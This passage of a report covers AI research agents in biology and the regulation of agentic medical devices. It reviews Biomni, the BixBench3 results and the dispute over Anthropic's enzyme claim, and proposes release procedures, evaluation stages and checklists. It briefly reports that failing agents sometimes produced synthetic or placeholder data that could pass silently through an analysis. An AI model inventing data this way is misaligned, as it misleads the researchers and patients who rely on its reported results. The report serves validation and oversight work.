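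The third study is the strongest because it ended in a physical result. Biomni planned how to insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. A scientist followed the protocol exactly and sequenced two of the resulting bacterial colonies, and both had the correct insert. But this was one routine procedure, and sequencing the plasmid does not show that the insert works in human cells. In a broader comparison, a blinded reviewer rated Biomni's cloning plans about as highly as an experienced scientist's. The preprint gives the number of tasks as 10 in one place and 20 in another.

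None of this evidence includes an error rate for open-ended questions, the kind featured in the case studies. A laboratory would want to know how often Biomni's new hypotheses hold up in follow-up experiments and how often scientists notice errors in its analysis.

### Evaluations by other groups

The most demanding test so far is *BixBench3*, from the company Edison Scientific. In this test, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the raw data from 20 published studies and asked them to reproduce 138 outputs, such as tables of genes that differ between two groups. The prompts specified the methods. An output passed if it was close enough to the published one to preserve its main biological meaning, and experts helped set that threshold.

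GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.46. The GPT and Claude models, and possibly the others, have successors. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41. It lost some points because it formatted some files incorrectly on three tasks, and those losses are weak evidence about its ability in biology.

Models performed worst on large datasets. Their average score was 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of data and 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 GB. The effect of longer analyses is less clear. The pass rate was 30% for outputs one step from the raw data, 44% at two steps and 24% at three or more. Koch and colleagues' abstract combines the first two groups, so it doesn't show that the pass rate was lower at one step than at two.

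An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The worst runs tended to stop early or repeat the same failed step, and they more often contained synthetic or placeholder data. Placeholder data is particularly dangerous in research because invented values can pass through every later step without an error message. Reviewers should trace each number in a report back to a raw file.

BixBench3 did not test Biomni, and the agents it tested did not have to choose a question or a method. Koch and colleagues describe GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark that comes closer to testing statistical judgement. Its 129 problems use simulated data that may contain errors, and each requires three to 13 decisions that depend on one another.

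BiomniBench, from a laboratory related to Biomni's, also grades the agent's process. Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni* reports that the best published setup, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 (since succeeded), scored 73.3 out of 100. It also reports that changing the harness affected scores more than moving to a newer model.

Other benchmarks cover different parts of the work. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) focuses on multistep pipelines, and *OmicsBench* (2026) focuses on study-sized tasks that take several turns. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) describes BioMed-AQA, whose 327 tasks also test how agents repair failed analyses.

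### Errors that produce a believable result

All four errors below can occur in code that runs without failing. Some of the numbers come from Biomni's case studies, but the preprint does not show that Biomni made these errors.

#### An unsuitable statistical test

Biomni analysed 227 nights of sleep from ten people and reported that regular sleep times were more strongly linked to good sleep than sleep duration was. Regularity is a property of a person over many nights, so a comparison between people has a sample size of ten. At the usual 5% level, a correlation across ten people must reach about 0.63 to be significant, but only about 0.13 if the test treats all 227 nights as independent.

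A reviewer can first identify the independent unit and compare the number of those units with the sample size in the code. The reviewer can then shuffle the outcome between people, keeping each person's nights together, and rerun the test, repeating both steps many times. If far more than 5% of the shuffled datasets give a significant result, the test is unsuitable.

#### Samples matched to the wrong labels

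An agent might sort a table of gene activity by sample number but leave the table of diagnoses in its original order, then join the two row by row. Every patient would get a diagnosis, but many would get the wrong one. The code should join the tables on an identifier and stop if any sample is missing or appears twice.

Software can detect mislabeled samples without relying on identifiers by comparing each patient's recorded sex with the activity of Y-chromosome genes, which should be active only in samples from males. In a study with equal numbers of men and women, randomly mixed labels would produce a mismatch in about half the samples. The check misses a swap between just two patients half the time, because they may be of the same sex. Comparing DNA variants across a patient's samples can catch many of these missed swaps.

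Database records can cause similar errors. Anthropic's *agents in biology* warns, for example, about agents treating partial genomes as complete.

#### One dataset to form and test a hypothesis

The preprint illustrates Biomni's planning with a request about cancer genes. The plan begins by clustering cells and finding genes whose activity differs. If the agent compares the clusters with one another, the usual p-values are too small, because the clustering algorithm grouped the cells so that the clusters would differ. The agent would find "significant" genes even if all the cells were of a single type.

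An analyst can reveal the problem by running the same code on simulated cells that have no real groups. The laboratory can prevent it by setting aside some patients before the agent starts and blocking access to their files. The agent then explores the remaining patients' data and records one hypothesis before anyone unlocks the withheld data to test it. Splitting each patient's cells between exploration and testing would be a weaker safeguard, because cells from the same patient resemble one another.

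#### Many analyses, one report

Biomni also searched for links among 652 lipids, 731 other small molecules and 1,470 proteins. There are about 2.5 million possible pairs of molecules from different groups. If no real links existed and the agent tested every pair at the 5% level, about 125,000 would look significant by chance. Standard corrections for multiple testing deal with this if the analyst knows how many tests the agent ran.

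An agent can also try different outlier rules, subgroups or models until one gives an interesting result. With 20 independent analyses and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The laboratory can check for this by counting every analysis in the log, including abandoned ones, and comparing the count with the report. People can defeat this check by starting a new session after each disappointing result, so the laboratory needs the logs from all sessions and a dated analysis plan.

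### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has repeated DNA sequences that resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic says the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 agents had searched a large DNA database and that the system's function was unknown.

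Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed Anthropic's account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished research with Claude. According to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

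Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, as The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an article reprinted from *The New York Times*. Two groups searching similar data can also find the same pattern independently.

A complete, dated record of the prompts would show how far people steered the agents, for example by naming a family of enzymes or choosing which candidates to pursue. Only the developer can document what the model had learned in training. Dated notes from Copenhagen could establish who made the finding first.

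Accounts of how much human guidance an agent received can differ even when no one is disputing them. In the text of the Biomni preprint, a researcher working with glucose monitors asks an open question about patterns in body heat. The preprint's figure shows a request to study how temperature changes after eating, followed by further instructions. Stanford University's announcement describes what seems to be the same case, but the user asks only for "interesting and plausible hypotheses". These differences leave it unclear whether Biomni came up with the link between meals and temperature or received it in the prompt.

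### A release procedure

On current evidence, a research agent is ready to draft an analysis when a researcher has chosen the method and can check the result. There is much less evidence for letting it choose both the question and the method. In either case, a laboratory could require these steps before it relies on the output:

1. **Isolate the code.** Scripps AI Enablement notes that Biomni runs the code it generates with system privileges by default, so a bad command could delete or alter other files. The agent should run in a container or virtual machine, with read-only raw data and network access only to approved databases.

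2. **Check the data permissions.** Someone has to confirm that patients' consent and any data agreements allow this use, and that the data may go to the company that runs the model. Huang and colleagues say that the public version of Biomni is not for protected health information. Unpublished results from collaborators need the same care.

3. **Pin the versions.** The record needs the same version details as a hospital's audit log, plus the software packages and a dated copy of anything the agent retrieved from a database. Otherwise, a later run may differ because a database changed.

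4. **Rerun from the log.** Someone other than the original user runs the saved code in a clean environment, without the language model, and compares every number and figure. This catches missing files and manual edits, but a wrong statistical test will give the same wrong answer again. Letting the agent start afresh several times is a separate test, which reveals how much the conclusion depends on its choices.

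5. **Repeat part of the analysis independently.** A statistician starts from the raw data and the research question, without seeing the agent's code. For a large project, this can cover the main result and a random sample of the others. A second agent is cheaper, but it should run on a different model.

6. **Get an expert's approval.** Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Medicine*, describe the researcher as a director who reviews intermediate results, so approval should begin with the plan, before the agent has produced a result that people want to believe. Before laboratory work, a specialist checks the exact sequences, materials, controls and safety requirements. Before publication, a named scientist confirms the number of analyses, the search for earlier work and the description of what people contributed.

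## Deciding whether an agent is ready for clinical use

Regulators assess a medical device for the purpose its manufacturer states, such as outlining liver tumours on CT scans of adults. An agent can combine its tools for purposes that nobody stated, and no manufacturer can test every sequence of tool calls. LesionAgent, for example, has 18 tools, so there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five calls (18⁵), and a typical read takes far more than five calls.

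The purpose can also change in the middle of a conversation. In the invented liver case, a doctor who has just read that the tumour is stable might ask, "Should we switch drugs?" An agent with a literature search tool can answer, but it would then be advising on treatment rather than measuring a tumour, which needs different evidence.

A narrow written purpose tells testers what to test and tells developers what the harness should block. For the liver agent it could read:

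> The software measures target lesions that a radiologist has chosen on contrast CT scans of adults with solid tumours, and calculates the RECIST 1.1 response. A radiologist searches for new lesions and confirms every outline before the result enters the record. The software does not recommend treatment.

### Why authorised tools do not make an authorised agent

Suppose a hospital buys a segmentation tool and a measuring tool, both authorised for sale, and connects them to a planner. Each authorisation covers particular patients, inputs and users. The segmentation tool's authorisation may depend on a radiologist picking the right scan and checking the outline before anyone measures it. In the agent, the planner picks the scan and passes the outline straight to the measuring tool, so the same segmentation tool runs without the checks that made it safe enough to sell.

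Errors also accumulate across steps. If a task takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all five right in only about 90% of cases (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), assuming errors at different steps are independent. Tools that each work correctly can still give a wrong result when combined, as with the volume error in the liver case.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view of language models inside devices. It intends to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured", not the underlying model alone, as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions. The same reasoning applies to the tools an agent calls.

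### When the language model changes

Many agents rely on a planner that another company runs and can replace. When that company replaces the planner, the agent's vendor has to test the whole agent again, even if the new planner is better on average.

In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new premarket submission. This suits a segmentation model that the manufacturer retrains on its own schedule and tests against a pass mark set in advance. It is harder to write such a plan for a planner that another company will replace, because the manufacturer doesn't know in advance when that will happen or what the new model will be.

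The FDA has asked for ideas on this problem. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, lists contracts and technical controls that detect updates among the options. The agency also suggests a voluntary master file. A model developer would describe its model to the FDA in confidence, and device makers could refer to that description with permission. Innolitics adds that the file could include a commitment to give notice of updates, but would not authorise the model for any medical use.

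A vendor can ask for a fixed version of the planner, or run an open model itself. A fixed version from another company lasts only until that company retires it. The vendor should therefore keep a set of test cases and test every new version on them before it is used with patients. Innolitics proposed rerunning such tests every night, which could also reveal unannounced changes. The vendor would need to replace some of the cases regularly, because developers who keep seeing the same ones will start to tune the agent to them.

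### What the law requires now

| | Binding rules | Guidance and standards | Proposed or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | FDA guidance on decision-support software (January 2026) | FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices (August 2026) |
| European Union | Medical Device Regulation; parts of the AI Act | A first AI Act standard, on quality management (October 2026) | AI Act duties for high-risk medical devices, from 2 August 2028 |
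| Great Britain | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Regulator's guidance on software and AI | Advice from a national commission on AI in healthcare |

#### United States

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. For example, a program that transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside the FDA's oversight unless it also suggested a diagnosis (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

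In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, one of which rules out any software that analyses a medical image, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. An agent that measures tumours on CT is therefore a device, even if a radiologist checks every result. An agent that only retrieves guidelines for a doctor might qualify if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but adding an image-analysis tool would disqualify it.

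The guidance offers no direct help with agents. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence.

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most went through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Showing equivalence could be difficult for an agent with no close predecessor.

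Sources disagree on whether any of these devices uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found none, and MedTech Dive also reports that no marketed device uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, names UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics says the product converses with users but follows a fixed protocol internally, which may be why others don't count it. UpDoc is also much narrower in scope than an agent that picks its own tools.

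The FDA's August 2026 paper discusses agents. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists autonomous multistep action, the use of external tools and reduced human review among the topics open for comment. But the FDA's web page introducing the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since key guidance followed the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices only after several years.

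#### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation also starts from the intended purpose. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets the rules.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight. It generally treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties, partly because the standards explaining how to comply were late. All but one of those standards are still in preparation. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Act covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so an agent can fall under it, but the 2024 text has no separate category for agents.

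#### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also define a device by its intended purpose. They predate language models and do not mention AI agents. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces them, set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. It also runs the AI Airlock programme, in which developers test products with its help, but neither initiative changes what the law requires.

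### Purpose, autonomy or a licence

Innolitics quotes the FDA's principle that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Regulating by purpose has the advantage of holding a simple script and an agent sold for the same job to the same standard, but it works less well for a product that can do many jobs. AgencyIQ's *What does the advent of generative AI mean* suggests that generative AI may have pushed the FDA's existing frameworks to the point of failure.

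Developers can help by choosing a system that suits the task. In *Precision oncology*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest using a language model for simple cancer tasks, a single agent for moderately complex ones and several cooperating agents for the most complex. The drawback is that the most complex tasks would go to the systems that are hardest to validate. Where a specialist model that always does the same thing exists, it may be the better choice.

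Regulators could also look at how independently the software acts. The FDA's paper has a grid with one axis for autonomy and one for the consequences of a wrong output. Autonomy runs from giving general information, through directing the user towards an action, to acting under supervision and then acting fully autonomously. Consequences run from limited to severe. In the examples Innolitics describes, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower than autonomously starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Measuring a tumour's diameter for a radiologist to confirm would also rank below automatically deciding to cancel the patient's next scan.

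*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with the usual method of assessing device risk, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. Less oversight makes harm more likely. Covington objects that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing US device classes. Supervision can also be weaker in practice than planned, because reviewers miss many errors.

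A third approach resembles how doctors are licensed. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgement without covering every case the doctor might meet, senior doctors supervise the newcomer, and reassessment follows. For a device, the FDA would start with benchmarks covering up to ten areas, depending on the product. The benchmark for agents would test whether the agent plans within safe limits, recognises tool errors and waits for a person before doing anything irreversible. Innolitics names three publications that the FDA cites for this approach, by Patel and Blumenthal, by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, and by Freyer and colleagues.

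The analogy between agents and doctors has limits. A doctor who passes a radiology exam can be relied on to know which side of the chest a tumour is on, but agents in MedFlowBench gave correct labels while pointing to the wrong place. An agent's planner may also be a different model a year later, whereas a doctor is still the same person. The FDA's paper also acknowledges the problem that public benchmarks may have ended up in a model's training data.

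The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a premarket study tests one version on one population, while monitoring continues and can find failures nobody predicted. It also says this would save manufacturers money. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in the past and may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring. The approach is most reasonable where errors show up quickly and do little harm. A missed progression may not show up until the next scan, by which time the patient has spent months on a drug that isn't working.

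AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request to go further for established types of radiology software. It would exempt certain detection and diagnosis products from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already has a clearance for a related product and monitors the new one. This would in effect license the manufacturer. But a good record with software that marks lung nodules is weak evidence that the same company can build a safe agent.

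### Evidence in five stages

The FDA's paper lists several ways to confirm performance in clinical settings, including tests on past cases, silent running and prospective studies. A hospital could arrange the evidence for a tumour-response agent as follows. The limits are examples, and the hospital should set its own before it has any results. An agent should enter the first stage only after passing fault tests.

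| Stage | Question | Main outcome | Failure criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective local test | Does it work on this hospital's old scans? | Share of progressions found | Lower 95% confidence limit below 90% |
| Silent running | Does it work on new patients in the live system? | Completed, correct results | Any result for the wrong patient, or over 5% of cases unfinished |
| Supervised use | Do radiologists do better with it? | Errors left after review, and time per case | More errors than without it |
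| Prospective trial | Does care improve? | Treatment decisions that were wrong or late | Worse than usual care by more than a preset margin |
| Monitoring | Does it still work? | Wrong response categories in a monthly audit | 10 or more in 100 cases |

**Retrospective local test.** The hospital needs enough scans that show progression to estimate the agent's sensitivity precisely. If the agent finds 57 of 60 progressions, its sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%, and the lower limit is too low to pass. If it finds 190 of 200, the lower limit rises to 91% and it passes. If one follow-up in five shows progression, the test needs about 1,000 follow-ups to include 200 progressions. The test should also count false reports of progression, because an agent that always reported progression would have 100% sensitivity.

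During **silent running**, the agent processes new patients' data, but their clinicians don't see the output. This reveals faults that tests on a curated set of old scans can miss, such as problems with a series that arrives late or a new scanner setting. It cannot show how clinicians would respond to the output. The hospital also needs a plan for when the agent and the radiologist disagree. If the agent reports disease progression that the radiologist missed, someone outside the test should check it within days, while the finding can still help the patient.

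**Supervised use.** Radiologists now see the agent's results and confirm them. The evaluation should compare radiologists working with the agent to radiologists working without it, because the hospital is choosing between the two. According to Digital Health Insights, which quotes the FDA's paper, the comparator depends on whether the device works in a team with a clinician or alone.

**Prospective trial.** An agent can measure tumours well and still not help patients, for example if doctors already make the right decisions without it. A trial could randomly assign patients to care with or without the agent, and a panel that doesn't know the assignments could judge the treatment decisions. To detect a fall in wrong or late decisions from 6% to 4% with 80% power, the trial would need about 1,860 patients in each group. Few hospitals could recruit that many alone, and the agent's planner might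 be out of date before the trial ended. According to the FDA's paper, some devices may not need a prospective study.

**Monitoring with a stop rule.** *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, an earlier article, calls for repeated monitoring of local performance after release. Suppose auditors check 100 random cases a month and the hospital accepts an error rate of 5%. If it pauses the agent whenever they find 10 or more errors, the rule works like this:

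| True error rate | Chance of a pause in any month |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

Over 12 months, an agent with an acceptable 5% error rate would have about a 29% chance of at least one unnecessary pause. A stricter rule would detect problems sooner but cause more unnecessary pauses. A result in the wrong patient's record or an unannounced change of planner, for example, should stop the agent at once, without waiting for the audit.

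### How far agents have got

Few agents have reached the later stages. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, found no agent with regulatory clearance for autonomous diagnosis. They conclude that agents have shown technical feasibility but no clinical benefit.

Renal-Agent, one of the larger examples in the review, combines vision-language, segmentation and classification models to assess kidney biopsies. Its developers used 15,000 biopsies from one hospital system and 1,200 from an outside group. The agent classified types of rejection with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but the test was retrospective and the results come from a conference abstract.

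Lu and colleagues list one prospective evaluation, which covered 3,804 patients and tested a multi-agent platform that matches patients with clinical trials. Two oncologists judged a separate set of its matches. Processing and clinical review together took a median of about 30 minutes per patient. Lu and colleagues could not establish whether the platform chooses its own tools. This kind of evaluation can show that a system runs in a working clinic, but not that patients do better. None of the agents in their review that interpret scans or slides had been tested in a prospective clinical trial. Fan and colleagues also call for prospective validation in real workflows.

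### A narrow system that works without a radiologist

Software can already report some scans alone if its task is narrow enough. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads all remaining examinations. The software is certified in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class, for use in organised screening only.

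The announcement confirms what Vara says it may sell, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara has not named the notified body. The article also points out that PRAIM, the study Vara cites, tested radiologists who used AI, not AI that reported alone. In PRAIM, which included 463,094 women at 12 German sites, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

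Even so, Vara's task is far easier to validate than an agent's. The input is always a screening mammogram, and the decision is whether it is clearly normal. Software that always runs the same steps has no tool choices to test. Cases are also plentiful, as Vara reports more than 250,000 screenings a month on its platform. If none of 30,000 cleared women had cancer, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of missed cancers would be about one in 10,000.

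Women whose mammograms the software clears need follow-up because a missed cancer may go undetected until symptoms appear or the next screening. Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, and returns a site to full radiologist reading if these signals move outside set limits. It can react quickly to a new mammography machine, but much more slowly to cancers that the software wrongly clears. A programme could shorten that delay by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms.

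Vara also moved towards independence in steps. In 2025 it announced certification as an independent second reader, with a radiologist still reading every mammogram. An older precedent is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. The developer of a tumour agent could similarly seek independence for one easily checked output, while a radiologist continues to confirm everything else.

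### Who is responsible for an error

Suppose the agent reports stable disease in a patient whose tumour has progressed. The vendor, the hospital and the radiologist could each have prevented the error. The vendor had switched to a new planner, the hospital had turned off a second segmentation model to save money, and the radiologist had signed the report without opening the tumour outlines.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
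|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The planner and its update dates | Notice of changes and known failures |
| Device vendor | The tools, prompt, harness and stated purpose | Evidence that the combination works, renewed after each update |
| Hospital | Scanners, settings, staffing and permitted users | Local tests, time for review and the decision to stop |
| Clinician | The question, the check and the decision | Reasonable care with the information on the screen |

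This division of work is fair, but courts may assign liability differently. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how the FDA's idea of comparing devices with average clinicians would fit with legal liability for harm. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces.

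Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes over the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital could do this unintentionally by connecting an organ segmentation tool to a planner and using the tool to measure tumours, although there is a limited exception for devices that hospitals make for their own use.

Agent One requires a physician to sign every report, but a signature is not enough to show that an agent is ready for clinical use, because a physician cannot notice a new planner or a wrong voxel spacing if the screen does not show it. The contract should therefore give the hospital notice of updates, access to complete logs and the right to switch the agent off without a penalty. It should also state who tells patients about an error and who pays for reviewing earlier cases.

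### Checklist for an agent that measures tumour response

A pass supports supervised use, in which a radiologist confirms every result. A single "no-go" stops the release. The numbers are the illustrative limits from the five stages.

| Check | Go | No-go |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One statement names the patients, scans, response criteria and user | The agent also answers questions about treatment |
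| Legal status | Authorisation covers the whole agent for this purpose, or an approved study does | Only the separate tools have authorisation |
| Versions | The vendor fixes every version and gives notice of changes | Another company can replace the planner unannounced |
| Calculation | Tested code applies RECIST 1.1 to diameters, using the smallest earlier sum | The planner does the arithmetic or chooses the threshold |
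| Scan history | The agent lists missing and unopened scans | It can report a response without the baseline scan |
| Fault tests | It stops or warns after a wrong outline, spacing or patient | It reports a response category as if nothing had happened |
| Local accuracy | At least 200 progressions tested, with a lower confidence limit of 90% or more | Results come only from other hospitals |
| Patient groups | Separate results for each scanner make and main tumour type | A good average hides a group with poor results |
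| Silent running | No wrong-patient results and at most 5% of cases unfinished | Staff had to repair cases by hand to reach that figure |
| Review | Radiologists can open each outline and have time to do so | The schedule assumes they will approve without looking |
| Monitoring | Monthly audits have a written stop rule | Nobody on duty has authority to stop the agent |
| Fallback | Staff can measure tumours without the agent the same day | Clinics would have to cancel appointments |
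| Responsibility | A signed contract covers updates, logs, errors and costs | The vendor's terms leave every error to the clinician |
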